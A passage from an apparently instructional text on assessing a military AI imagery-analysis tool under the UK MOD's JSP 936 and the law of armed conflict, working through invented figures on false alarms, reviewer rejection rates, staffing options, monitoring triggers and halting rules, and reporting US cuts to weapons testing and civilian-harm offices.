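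Fixed limits prevent such trade-offs. A team might decide, for example, that no amount of saved time can justify more reports that mistake a bus for a military vehicle. Such a limit gives some protection to people who have no say in the decision, and a team under pressure cannot easily argue it away. Paragraph 91 of JSP 936 comes close to a fixed limit. It requires teams to safely halt the development or deployment of a system when severe harms are occurring, significant negative impacts are imminent or catastrophic risks are present. But work may resume once the risks "can be sufficiently managed", a phrase the directive does not define.

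The directive contains no list of forbidden systems either. According to its cover material, a concept might be impossible to deliver ethically, but it is much more likely that developers could make it acceptable. *Integrators at war* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2026) reports Overton's criticism that JSP 936 is "a doctrine of process, not prohibition" which makes civilian deaths a question of trade-offs. This is a fair criticism of the directive's own tests, although the law forbids some of those trade-offs anyway.

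Limits also have drawbacks. Someone has to choose the number, and people may come to treat anything below it as allowed. The US military used to set a number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needed more senior approval. Critics argue that this threshold encouraged commanders to see deaths below it as acceptable. A limit of zero would avoid this, but it would rule out both the tool and the existing manual search.

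A team can instead choose an option that remains acceptable under the worst plausible assumptions. This suits decision support because nobody knows how carefully tired analysts will review flags in a war, and the team can ask whether it could accept the results of careless review without estimating how likely that is. But the team has to judge which assumptions are plausible, so a determined pessimist can block any proposal, and a cautious team may give up a large and likely gain to avoid a remote loss. The team must also consider the worst case of working without the tool, or the method will favour whatever the unit does now.

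These methods work better together. The team can first discard options that break the law or a fixed limit, then those with an unacceptable worst case. Totals can help it choose among the rest, provided it keeps hours, vehicles and false alarms in separate columns. The team then uses the matrix to determine who has to approve the choice.

### Legal limits on the trade

The main rules on attacks are in *Additional Protocol I* (1977) to the Geneva Conventions. They bind the people who plan and decide on attacks, however those people obtained their information.

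**Distinction** means directing attacks only at military objectives. If there is doubt whether a person is a civilian, Article 50 requires the attacker to treat that person as one. Article 52 contains a similar presumption for objects normally used for civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. The Protocol does not express doubt as a percentage. Sari and Evans (2026) point out in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict* that there is no agreement on whether high certainty means a probability of 0.72, 0.81 or 0.98. A team therefore cannot declare that a report with a 68 per cent chance of being correct is good enough for a strike.

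The proportionality rule prohibits an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Shorter shifts do not count as part of that advantage, because they come from having the software and not from the attack itself. The rule also covers only harm that the attacker expects. If a commander strikes a flour lorry in the belief that it is a launcher with no civilians nearby, the legal question is whether the commander verified the target properly.

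**Feasible precautions** matter most for decision support. Article 57 of the Protocol requires "constant care" to spare civilians, and those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. Breeze (2023), in *AI in Weapons Systems Evidence*, notes that the British military manual repeats the duty to verify and that this duty is customary law, which binds even states that have not joined the Protocol.

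Sari and Evans explain "feasible" as practicable or practically possible in all the circumstances at the time, humanitarian and military. A headquarters that chooses when to strike a planned target can reasonably be expected to reach greater certainty than a patrol returning fire in an ambush. An honest and reasonable mistake does not break the rule, even if many civilians die.

Saving staff time does not excuse skipping a feasible precaution, because the duty is to do everything feasible. A tool that frees 37.6 hours a day makes more checks feasible. If an analyst needs 15 minutes to compare a site with older images, a unit that used to spend all its time on empty tiles now has time to do it. The legal position is less clear if managers cut the freed posts and a commander later explains that no analyst was available. Feasibility depends on the circumstances at the time, and the Protocol's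 text does not specifically address a shortage that the armed force created itself. An assessor should not approve a staffing plan that relies on this excuse.

Other MOD material supports a strict reading. The *UK MOD Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR) Baseline Study 2024/25* (2026) describes the UK's obligations under the law of armed conflict as "not treated as aspirational or discretionary". The training card *How do we balance military effectiveness with broader impacts on humans* says that military necessity does not permit whatever it takes to win. If the only way to achieve an aim is unlawful, the armed force has to accept failure.

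Sari and Evans think the MOD has nevertheless neglected the law. In JSP 936's section on law and ethics, they count almost 50 paragraphs on ethics and only three on law. They also work through a fictional case from the Dstl training cards, in which a system frees several staff posts and recommends an urgent strike based on flawed information about civilian movements. Unless the commander has good reason to think the system meets the legal standard, staff have to review its output. If they do not, the strike is "no better than flipping a coin" and may be indiscriminate. But if they reassess everything by hand, targeting slows to human speed and the system loses much of its benefit.

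The dilemma is less severe for a search tool, because few of its outputs lead to a strike. In the invented unit, ten reports a day might lead to one. Spending 20 minutes on each report, 15 on further checks and 5 on finding an independent source, would take 3.3 hours a day, less than a tenth of the time saved. A system that recommended 1,000 strikes a day could not resolve the dilemma so easily, because the same work would take 333 hours a day.

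### When speed protects people

Rejecting a tool can also lead to deaths. DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from a US defence institute, warns that leaders who hold back may "accept foreseeable and avoidable harm for the sake of moral safety". In the foreword to JSP 936, the MOD suggests that AI can make operational planning faster and more rigorous, and can reduce casualties when used in dangerous work. *Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025) describes similar claims that faster analysis could reduce human error and civilian harm, but questions them.

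The imagery tool shows how this could happen. Seven analysts working without it need almost six hours to get through a day's tiles. A missile launcher in the last tile could fire on troops or townspeople long before anyone sees it and can warn them, so in this case a slow search is no more humane than a fast one.

How much faster the warning comes depends on staffing. If all 244 flags arrive together, one analyst needs just over four hours to review them, three need about 80 minutes, and seven need 35 minutes. A unit that cuts its staff from seven to one therefore gives up most of the speed that might have saved lives.

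*UK crossing the line as it implements use of AI*, by the campaign group Drone Wars, makes the opposing case about the British Army's Asgard programme. It accepts that algorithms process data much faster than people, but argues that faster targeting decisions significantly erode oversight.

Both arguments have merit, but they apply to different uses of the same information. A warning needs less certainty than a strike. If the tool mistakes a grain lorry for a launcher, troops who take cover lose an hour, whereas a missile fired at the lorry kills the driver. The unit could send unconfirmed warnings at once and still withhold targets until someone has checked them. False warnings can also do harm, since frightened troops may shoot at the lorry, and troops who receive too many false alarms may ignore the next warning. Still, the need to warn troops quickly is a weak reason to strike before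 a target has been checked.

### The break-even rejection rate

Whether the tool reduces false alarms depends on its reviewers. Each day it raises 199 false flags, while unaided analysts report 50 false alarms. If *r* is the share of false flags that reviewers reject, the tool does better only when:

199 × (1 − *r*) < 50

Reviewers must therefore reject more than about 75 per cent of false flags. They could do this by rejecting every flag, so the team needs a second condition. The tool correctly flags 45 vehicles and unaided analysts find 40, so reviewers must also accept more than 40 of the 45 correct flags (about 89 per cent).

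The first threshold depends on conditions. If the baseline was really 40 false alarms, reviewers would have to reject about 80 per cent of false flags. If snow doubled the number of false flags, they would have to reject about 87 per cent while also having far more flags to review. A team should work out the threshold for the worst conditions in which it intends to use the tool.

Suppose the team then runs a trial at the pace of the busiest hour, and analysts reject 234 of 300 false flags, or 78 per cent. With a sample of that size, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 73 to 82 per cent, which would mean between 36 and 54 false alarms a day. Despite the apparent pass, the team cannot yet claim that the tool reduces false alarms when analysts are busy.

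Passing would not be enough either, because even with careful review the tool more than triples the number of reports that mistake a bus for a military vehicle. A fixed limit on such reports would rule out using the tool to nominate targets until the supplier or the unit had solved that problem.

### Skill loss on the worst days

With careful review, the unit reports nearly three more vehicles a day than it would without the tool. Over 355 days, that comes to roughly 1,000 additional finds. Now suppose that the tool is unavailable on the other ten days and that analysts have lost some skill. They find 32 vehicles a day unaided instead of 40, so the unit loses 80 finds a year. (These figures are invented, since the evidence of skill loss is mixed and comes from other professions.)

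The gain of 1,000 finds is much larger than the loss of 80, but outages are most likely when an enemy is jamming communications or attacking, which is when a missed launcher is most dangerous. The loss would cancel the gain if a find on an outage day were worth about 12 times as much as one on an ordinary day. That is quite possible, because a report that may only add a symbol to a map on a quiet day may save a company of soldiers during an attack.

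The calculation also assumes that seven analysts are available to search all the tiles. If the unit has kept only one, she can search 1,440 tiles in six hours and will find about five vehicles. The unit then finds about 350 fewer vehicles over the ten days, and the gain is cancelled if a vehicle found on an outage day is worth only three times as much as one found on an ordinary day. Cutting staff would do more damage than the loss of skill, and training cannot repair that damage.

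### Comparing four options

The team could do without the tool, or adopt it fully, with one analyst whose reports go straight to the targeting staff. It could keep three analysts and reserve about 14 of their 18 viewing hours for second reviews, further checks and unaided practice. Or it could keep the three analysts but use the tool only for search, so that no vehicle goes onto a target list unless a source other than the flagged image supports it.

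The table assumes that a second analyst has to agree with each report when three are available, and that the two reviewers' errors are partly correlated (ρ = 0.5).

| | No tool | Full adoption | Adoption with reserved time | Search only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts | 7 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Viewing time per day | 41.7 hours | 4.1 hours | 18 hours | 18 hours |
| Vehicles reported, careful review | 40 | 43 | 42 | 42 |
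| False alarms, careful review | 50 | 20 | 11 | 11 |
| False alarms, hurried review | – | 80 | 56 | 56 |
| Vehicles found on an outage day | 40 | about 5 | 14 to 17 | 14 to 17 |
| Can a false alarm alone put a vehicle on a target list? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Full adoption saves the most time but has the worst results when something goes wrong. If reviewers rush, false alarms rise well above the baseline, and if the tool fails, the unit can barely search at all. A team that looked only at hours and expected errors would probably choose full adoption.

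Refusing the tool needs as much justification as adopting it. Without the tool, the unit is left with 50 false alarms a day, more than any of the other options produce with careful review. In the worst case, when the unit has only 20 hours of analyst time a day, it finds about 19 vehicles instead of 40.

Reserving time for checks uses 14 of the 37.6 saved hours, but the benefits are substantial. The second reviewer nearly halves the false alarms, and the unit can still do some searching in an outage. However, the option narrowly fails the worst-case test. If both reviewers hurry, they let through 56 false alarms, slightly more than the baseline, and any of these could lead to a strike. The option also includes no specific measure for buses.

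Search only is the best choice on these figures. Hurried reviewers would still put 56 false reports on the map, but each would need support from a second source before anyone could propose a strike. Troops would still get early warnings. However, strikes would be delayed, and launchers that no other source has seen would escape. The rule works only if staff follow it, so every entry on the target list should name its second source.

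Better evidence would change the choice. The team could reasonably propose adoption with reserved time if a larger trial showed that analysts reject at least 85 per cent of false flags in the busiest hour, and if the supplier reduced the mistakes about buses. If other sources could almost never confirm a report, the search-only option would offer little beyond warnings, and the team would have to consider whether the warnings were worth the money.

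### A weak justification and a defensible one

A weak justification for the imagery tool might read:

> The tool is 98 per cent accurate and cuts viewing time by 90 per cent. A trained analyst reviews every flag before the unit reports it. The risk to civilians is therefore minimal, and the benefits clearly outweigh it.

The first two sentences are true, but they don't support the third. Accuracy is high because most tiles are empty, and the saving goes to the unit rather than to civilians. The text gives no evidence that the analyst's review works, and it doesn't compare the tool with any alternative.

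A defensible justification is longer and includes figures that count against the proposal:

> The unit will use the tool to search daytime images of one region. It will keep three analysts, who between them will spend 18 hours a day viewing images instead of 41.7. No vehicle may go onto a target list unless a source other than the flagged image supports it, and an analyst will compare recent and older images of the site before any planned strike. In a trial at the pace of the busiest hour, analysts rejected 78 per cent of 300 false flags, but the true rate may be as low as 73 per cent. At that rate, a single reviewer would pass on 54 false reports a day, compared with 50 without the tool. Even with careful review, reports that mistake a bus for a military vehicle rise from 3 a day to 10, so the team does not propose using the tool to nominate targets. If the tool fails, the unit will find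 14 to 17 of 50 vehicles a day instead of 40. Troops and civilians within range of the missed vehicles bear this risk, and the commander has accepted it in writing. The team rejected full adoption because the unit could then find only about five vehicles a day if the tool failed. It rejected continuing without the tool because that would leave 50 false reports a day and slower warnings. The team could not consult residents of the region and relied on a regional expert and records of past civilian harm.

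An approver could disagree with specific parts of this, but only with the conclusion of the weak version. She might think that 14 vehicles on an outage day is too few and ask for a fourth analyst, or object that the commander has accepted a risk that mostly falls on other people.

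## Monitoring the system in use and deciding when to stop

Even the defensible justification for the imagery tool rests on a trial of one version of the model, in one region, with one group of analysts. As these change, the trial becomes weaker evidence of how the tool performs.

Updates are the most obvious reason a system's performance can change during use. Paragraph 172 of JSP 936 requires teams to test an updated model for both existing and new behaviours, because a model can lose old abilities while it learns new ones. For example, retraining a tool to recognise a new launcher could make it worse at finding an older type. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, argue that generative models change too often for the military to test them once and then use them indefinitely. They welcome faster adoption of AI, but object that a Pentagon strategy from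 January 2026 requires adoption of the most advanced models within 30 days of release and created a board that can waive testing requirements not set by law.

Repeating the trial of 300 false flags for each update would take only about five hours of the analysts' time, although someone would also have to prepare new images.

The people change too. If analysts serve staggered two-year tours, about half of those who took part in the trial will have left a year later. Those who remain may trust the tool too much after months of correct flags, or too little after one embarrassing mistake. A manager may raise quotas, and the enemy may learn which vehicles the tool misses.

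### A monitoring plan

Paragraphs 179 and 180 of JSP 936 require monitoring of both the operating environment and the AI's performance at an "appropriate" rate. They set no figures, so each team has to choose its own. The triggers below are invented for a system in which one analyst reviews each flag and, when working carefully, accepts about 26 per cent of flags.

| Measure | What it can reveal | Trigger |
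|---|---|---|
| Seconds spent per review | Hurry, or a quota that someone has raised without a new assessment | Median below 45 seconds in any week |
| Acceptance rate | A change in the model, the region or the checking | 5 percentage points above or below 26 per cent |
| Seeded errors (false flags planted on purpose) | Whether analysts still catch mistakes | Investigate below 85 per cent rejected; halt below 75 per cent |
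| Unaided skill test | Whether the unit could work without the tool | 10 percentage points below the score before launch |
| Fatigue reports | Overload that daily averages hide | Two analysts in one week say they were too tired to check properly |
| Corrections by later analysts | Errors that got through review | More than 40 per cent of rechecked reports are wrong (about 32 per cent is normal) |
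| Civilian-harm reports traced to the tool's output | Whether errors have reached people on the ground | One credible report |

Several of these measures can look good when something is wrong. An image left open during a coffee break counts as a long review. A month may pass without fatigue reports because analysts are afraid to complain, or without corrections because nobody rechecked anything. JSP 936 recommends extra checks by a subject matter expert where AI supports important or risky decisions. The unit could have that expert recheck a fixed number of reports each week.

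Tracing civilian harm takes the most preparation. For each report, the unit has to record the flag, the model version, the analyst's decision and any second source, and keep that record attached when the report reaches a target list. Otherwise the unit may be unable to say whether AI played a part in a strike, as happened to the US military after the al-Qaim strike.

The team should set the triggers before launch and name the person who must act on each one, because once a unit depends on the tool, its managers will find it easy to explain away a bad month.

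### Two causes of a rising acceptance rate

Suppose the share of flags that analysts accept rises from 26 to 40 per cent over four months. The supplier's updates may have removed many false flags, or the analysts may have stopped checking properly.

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate in both cases | 26% | 31% | 36% | 40% |
| **Better model:** seeded errors rejected | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
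| **Better model:** false reports per day | 20 | 14 | 10 | 8 |
| **Weaker checking:** seeded errors rejected | 90% | 84% | 78% | 73% |
| **Weaker checking:** false reports per day | 20 | 32 | 44 | 54 |

By the fourth month, the unit with the better model sends out 8 false reports a day, while the unit with weaker checking sends out 54, more than the 50 that analysts produced without the tool. Both units have the same acceptance rate, and only the seeded errors show which one has a problem.

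The number of flags per day is some evidence, since the better model would cut it from 244 to about 128. But the number would also fall if the enemy hid its vehicles, and it might not fall if a manager widened the search area.

With 100 seeded errors a month, the drop from 90 to 84 per cent could easily be chance, but a drop to 78 per cent probably isn't. Reviewing the seeded errors would take an analyst 100 minutes, plus time for the ordinary flags mixed in. After each update, the team also needs new seeded errors that match the mistakes the new version makes, because analysts may easily spot the old ones and still miss the new ones.

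### Reassessing and halting under JSP 936

A team must repeat its ethical risk assessment after a material change in scope or outputs (paragraph 86). Paragraph 92 also requires risk management throughout the system's life, with "re-assessment as necessary", because hidden risks can emerge and AI systems can adapt even if nobody has altered the project. It sets no interval, so a team that isn't looking for changes could go for years without finding a reason to reassess, though agreed triggers make this less likely.

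The halting rule in paragraph 91 also covers cases less grave than those described earlier. For example, an operational system that behaves outside acceptable bounds "must be taken out of use until reviewed at the appropriate level". This rule is useful only if someone has defined the bounds. For the imagery tool, the break-even rejection rate of about 75 per cent is a natural limit.

If analysts check the output less carefully, the software still performs exactly as it did at launch, so a manager could read the rule narrowly and claim that the system is within bounds and the analysts are the problem. People on the ground face the same danger whether the fault lies with the software or the analysts. The team should therefore define the bounds in terms of the reports that leave the cell.

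### Why a unit may keep using a failing tool

The paragraph does not specify who can order a halt, and during an operation that person may be hard to find or reluctant to act. If the unit stops using the tool and then misses a launcher, the commander's own troops may die that day, and the cause will be obvious. If the unit keeps using it, the victims of a false report are more likely to be strangers, whose deaths may not be discovered for months.

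Staff cuts make the decision to halt much harder, because a unit with only one analyst left would find about five vehicles a day by hand. Its commander might reasonably prefer 54 false reports a day to losing almost all the real ones. The unit would then keep using the system despite the halting rule. An approver who allows the staff cuts should know that they also make a halt less likely.

Short of switching the tool off, the unit could go back to the previous version, stop using the tool in snow, or keep sending warnings to troops while barring its reports from target lists. Paragraph 91 requires a halt to happen "in a safe manner", which is difficult to do for the first time during a battle, so the unit could also arrange in advance to borrow enough analysts for a full manual search and practise a halt with them.

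Keeping a second model available may help where the software comes from a commercial supplier. Kane and Chaudhry report that on 1 May 2026, after a dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon raised the number of AI suppliers authorised for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. With more suppliers, a headquarters could replace a failing model without stopping work, provided someone had tested the replacement. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the Pentagon has not expanded its evaluation capacity to match.

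### Independent testing in the United States

Both the unit using a tool and the company supplying it have an interest in its continued use. An independent checker needs access to the data, the expertise to understand it, and protection from people who want a favourable answer.

Congress created the Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to be such a checker, after scandals over weapons testing. Its director reports to both the defence secretary and Congress. On 27 May 2025, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel and ended its contractor support. His memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), justified the changes on the grounds that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions"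 that slowed the delivery of the best systems to troops, and that the changes would save more than $300 million a year.

Estimates of the office's earlier size differ. Military Times (2025) reported 94 staff, 82 of them civilians, but Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), counted 126 authorised civilian posts. Vacant posts may explain the gap.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee the 173 weapons programmes on its list. Staff told the auditors they had to cover more programmes, or programmes outside their expertise, and that this raised the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented faults. They also lost access to test data for about two months when work stopped on a support contract. Much of this evidence comes from people whose own office had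 been cut, although the loss of posts and data is well documented. The evidence also concerns weapons in general rather than decision-support AI.

On 12 August 2026, members of the congressional armed services committees wrote to Hegseth asking him to reverse the cuts (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). They cited GAO's finding that the list had shrunk from 265 programmes to 173, a drop for which GAO identified several causes. Only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a fast-track purchasing route were on the list in February 2026, and staff feared that the armed services might use that route to avoid operational testing. The lawmakers added that the testing office's public annual reports had disappeared from its website by 31 July.

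### Investigating civilian harm

The US military also had specialists who could investigate whether a strike had killed civilians and so help trace errors to their source. A 2022 action plan placed them at the regional commands and set up a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence for training, research and data. Just Security describes the plan as more than 100 actions over four years.

*Hegseth cuts Pentagon work on preventing civilian harm* (Ismay and Khan, March 2025) reported that the Pentagon had told staff of its civilian-harm policy office that both their office and the centre would close. The Daily Herald noted that formally closing the centre needed Congress's approval. In May the Pentagon asked Congress to repeal the law requiring the centre, according to Army Times (2026). The Army then absorbed the centre into its policy offices. In *Army Eliminates Office for Minimizing Civilian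 Deaths on Battlefields* (2025), one official calls this streamlining and another "strategic sidelining".

According to ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed*, the acting Army secretary justified cutting the program by calling it redundant in a February 2025 memo, but the Joint Staff disagreed. Hegseth asked commanders to choose between a 65 per cent staff cut, a small central office and abolition. Nine chose the 65 per cent cut, which preserved the most, and two rejected all three options. US Central Command warned that cuts would increase the risk of misidentifying targets. It wanted to keep all 16 of its specialists and said it needed at least nine, but it had one when the war with Iran began. (Officials quoted in the earlier account of Minab put the original team at ten.) Across the military, the number of specialists fell from a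 little under 200 to about two dozen.

The DoW Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoW's Implementation of the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2026) examined whether the department had followed the 2022 plan. According to Stars and Stripes (2026), it found that officials had made progress until 2025, then began shutting down parts of the programme, possibly in breach of federal law. The Intercept (2026) adds that the military had stopped funding a database of civilian harm. In the week the evaluation came out, the top commander of the Iran war said the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals.

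Some of the work has moved to software. In July, The Intercept (2026) reported that the centre had used Maven to develop a tool that gives commanders more complete information about civilians in an area. A defence official said it provided a "better layer of protection". The tool may well help, but because it was built on the targeting platform, it could share that platform's errors. If both relied on a record that still listed a school as a barracks, neither would reveal the mistake.

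The Pentagon may partly reverse the staff cuts. In April 2026 its policy chief proposed 70 full-time posts and moving the centre from the Army to the Joint Staff, ProPublica reports. *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* (Fadel and Bowman, 2026) reports that Hegseth had not signed the proposal by 31 August, and no later decision appears to be public. RecentlyHeard's *A Tragedy In Iran Might Persuade Hegseth To Change Course* quotes an official who said the arrangements were under "strategic reassessment" and would continue to comply with the law.

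### Yearly statements and newer proposals

In Britain, the board of each top-level defence organisation must send the second permanent secretary a yearly Statement of AI Ethical Assurance, backed by auditable evidence (paragraph 99 of JSP 936). This creates a regular record, but the organisations are reporting on themselves, to an official who also approves the riskiest projects. A yearly statement could also reveal a problem months late. In the invented series, the unit with weaker checking went past the baseline for false alarms within four months, which could be eight months before the next statement.

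The American testing office had more formal independence, since it had its own statute and reported directly to Congress, but it still lost most of its staff. Legal independence therefore needs secure funding and staffing as well. A law for the 2026 financial year requires the Pentagon to request enough money for the office to do its job, but the lawmakers who wrote to Hegseth said the Pentagon was not complying.

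Recent proposals are more specific about what checkers need. GAO made 13 recommendations on weapons-testing policy in December 2025, but the Pentagon had addressed none of them by August, according to the lawmakers' letter. In June 2026, GAO suggested that Congress consider whether to require oversight of fast-track programmes and whether the Pentagon needs its own store of test data instead of relying on a contractor's.

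*Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, 2026) offers a civilian portfolio of measures, each classed as technical, organisational or both. Under one measure, an organisation responds to manipulative practices by correcting them, changing the design or restricting the AI's use. The portfolio is a training aid that users must adapt to each case. Prégent and Grinbaum have piloted it in training sessions, which cannot show whether the measures prevent harm. The portfolio's format would still suit a monitoring plan, because it pairs each concern with something a person can do.

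A team from outside the unit could run the imagery tool's seeded-error test every month and keep its own copy of the logs. The team should report to someone who has the authority to order a halt and who neither commands the unit nor approved the purchase.
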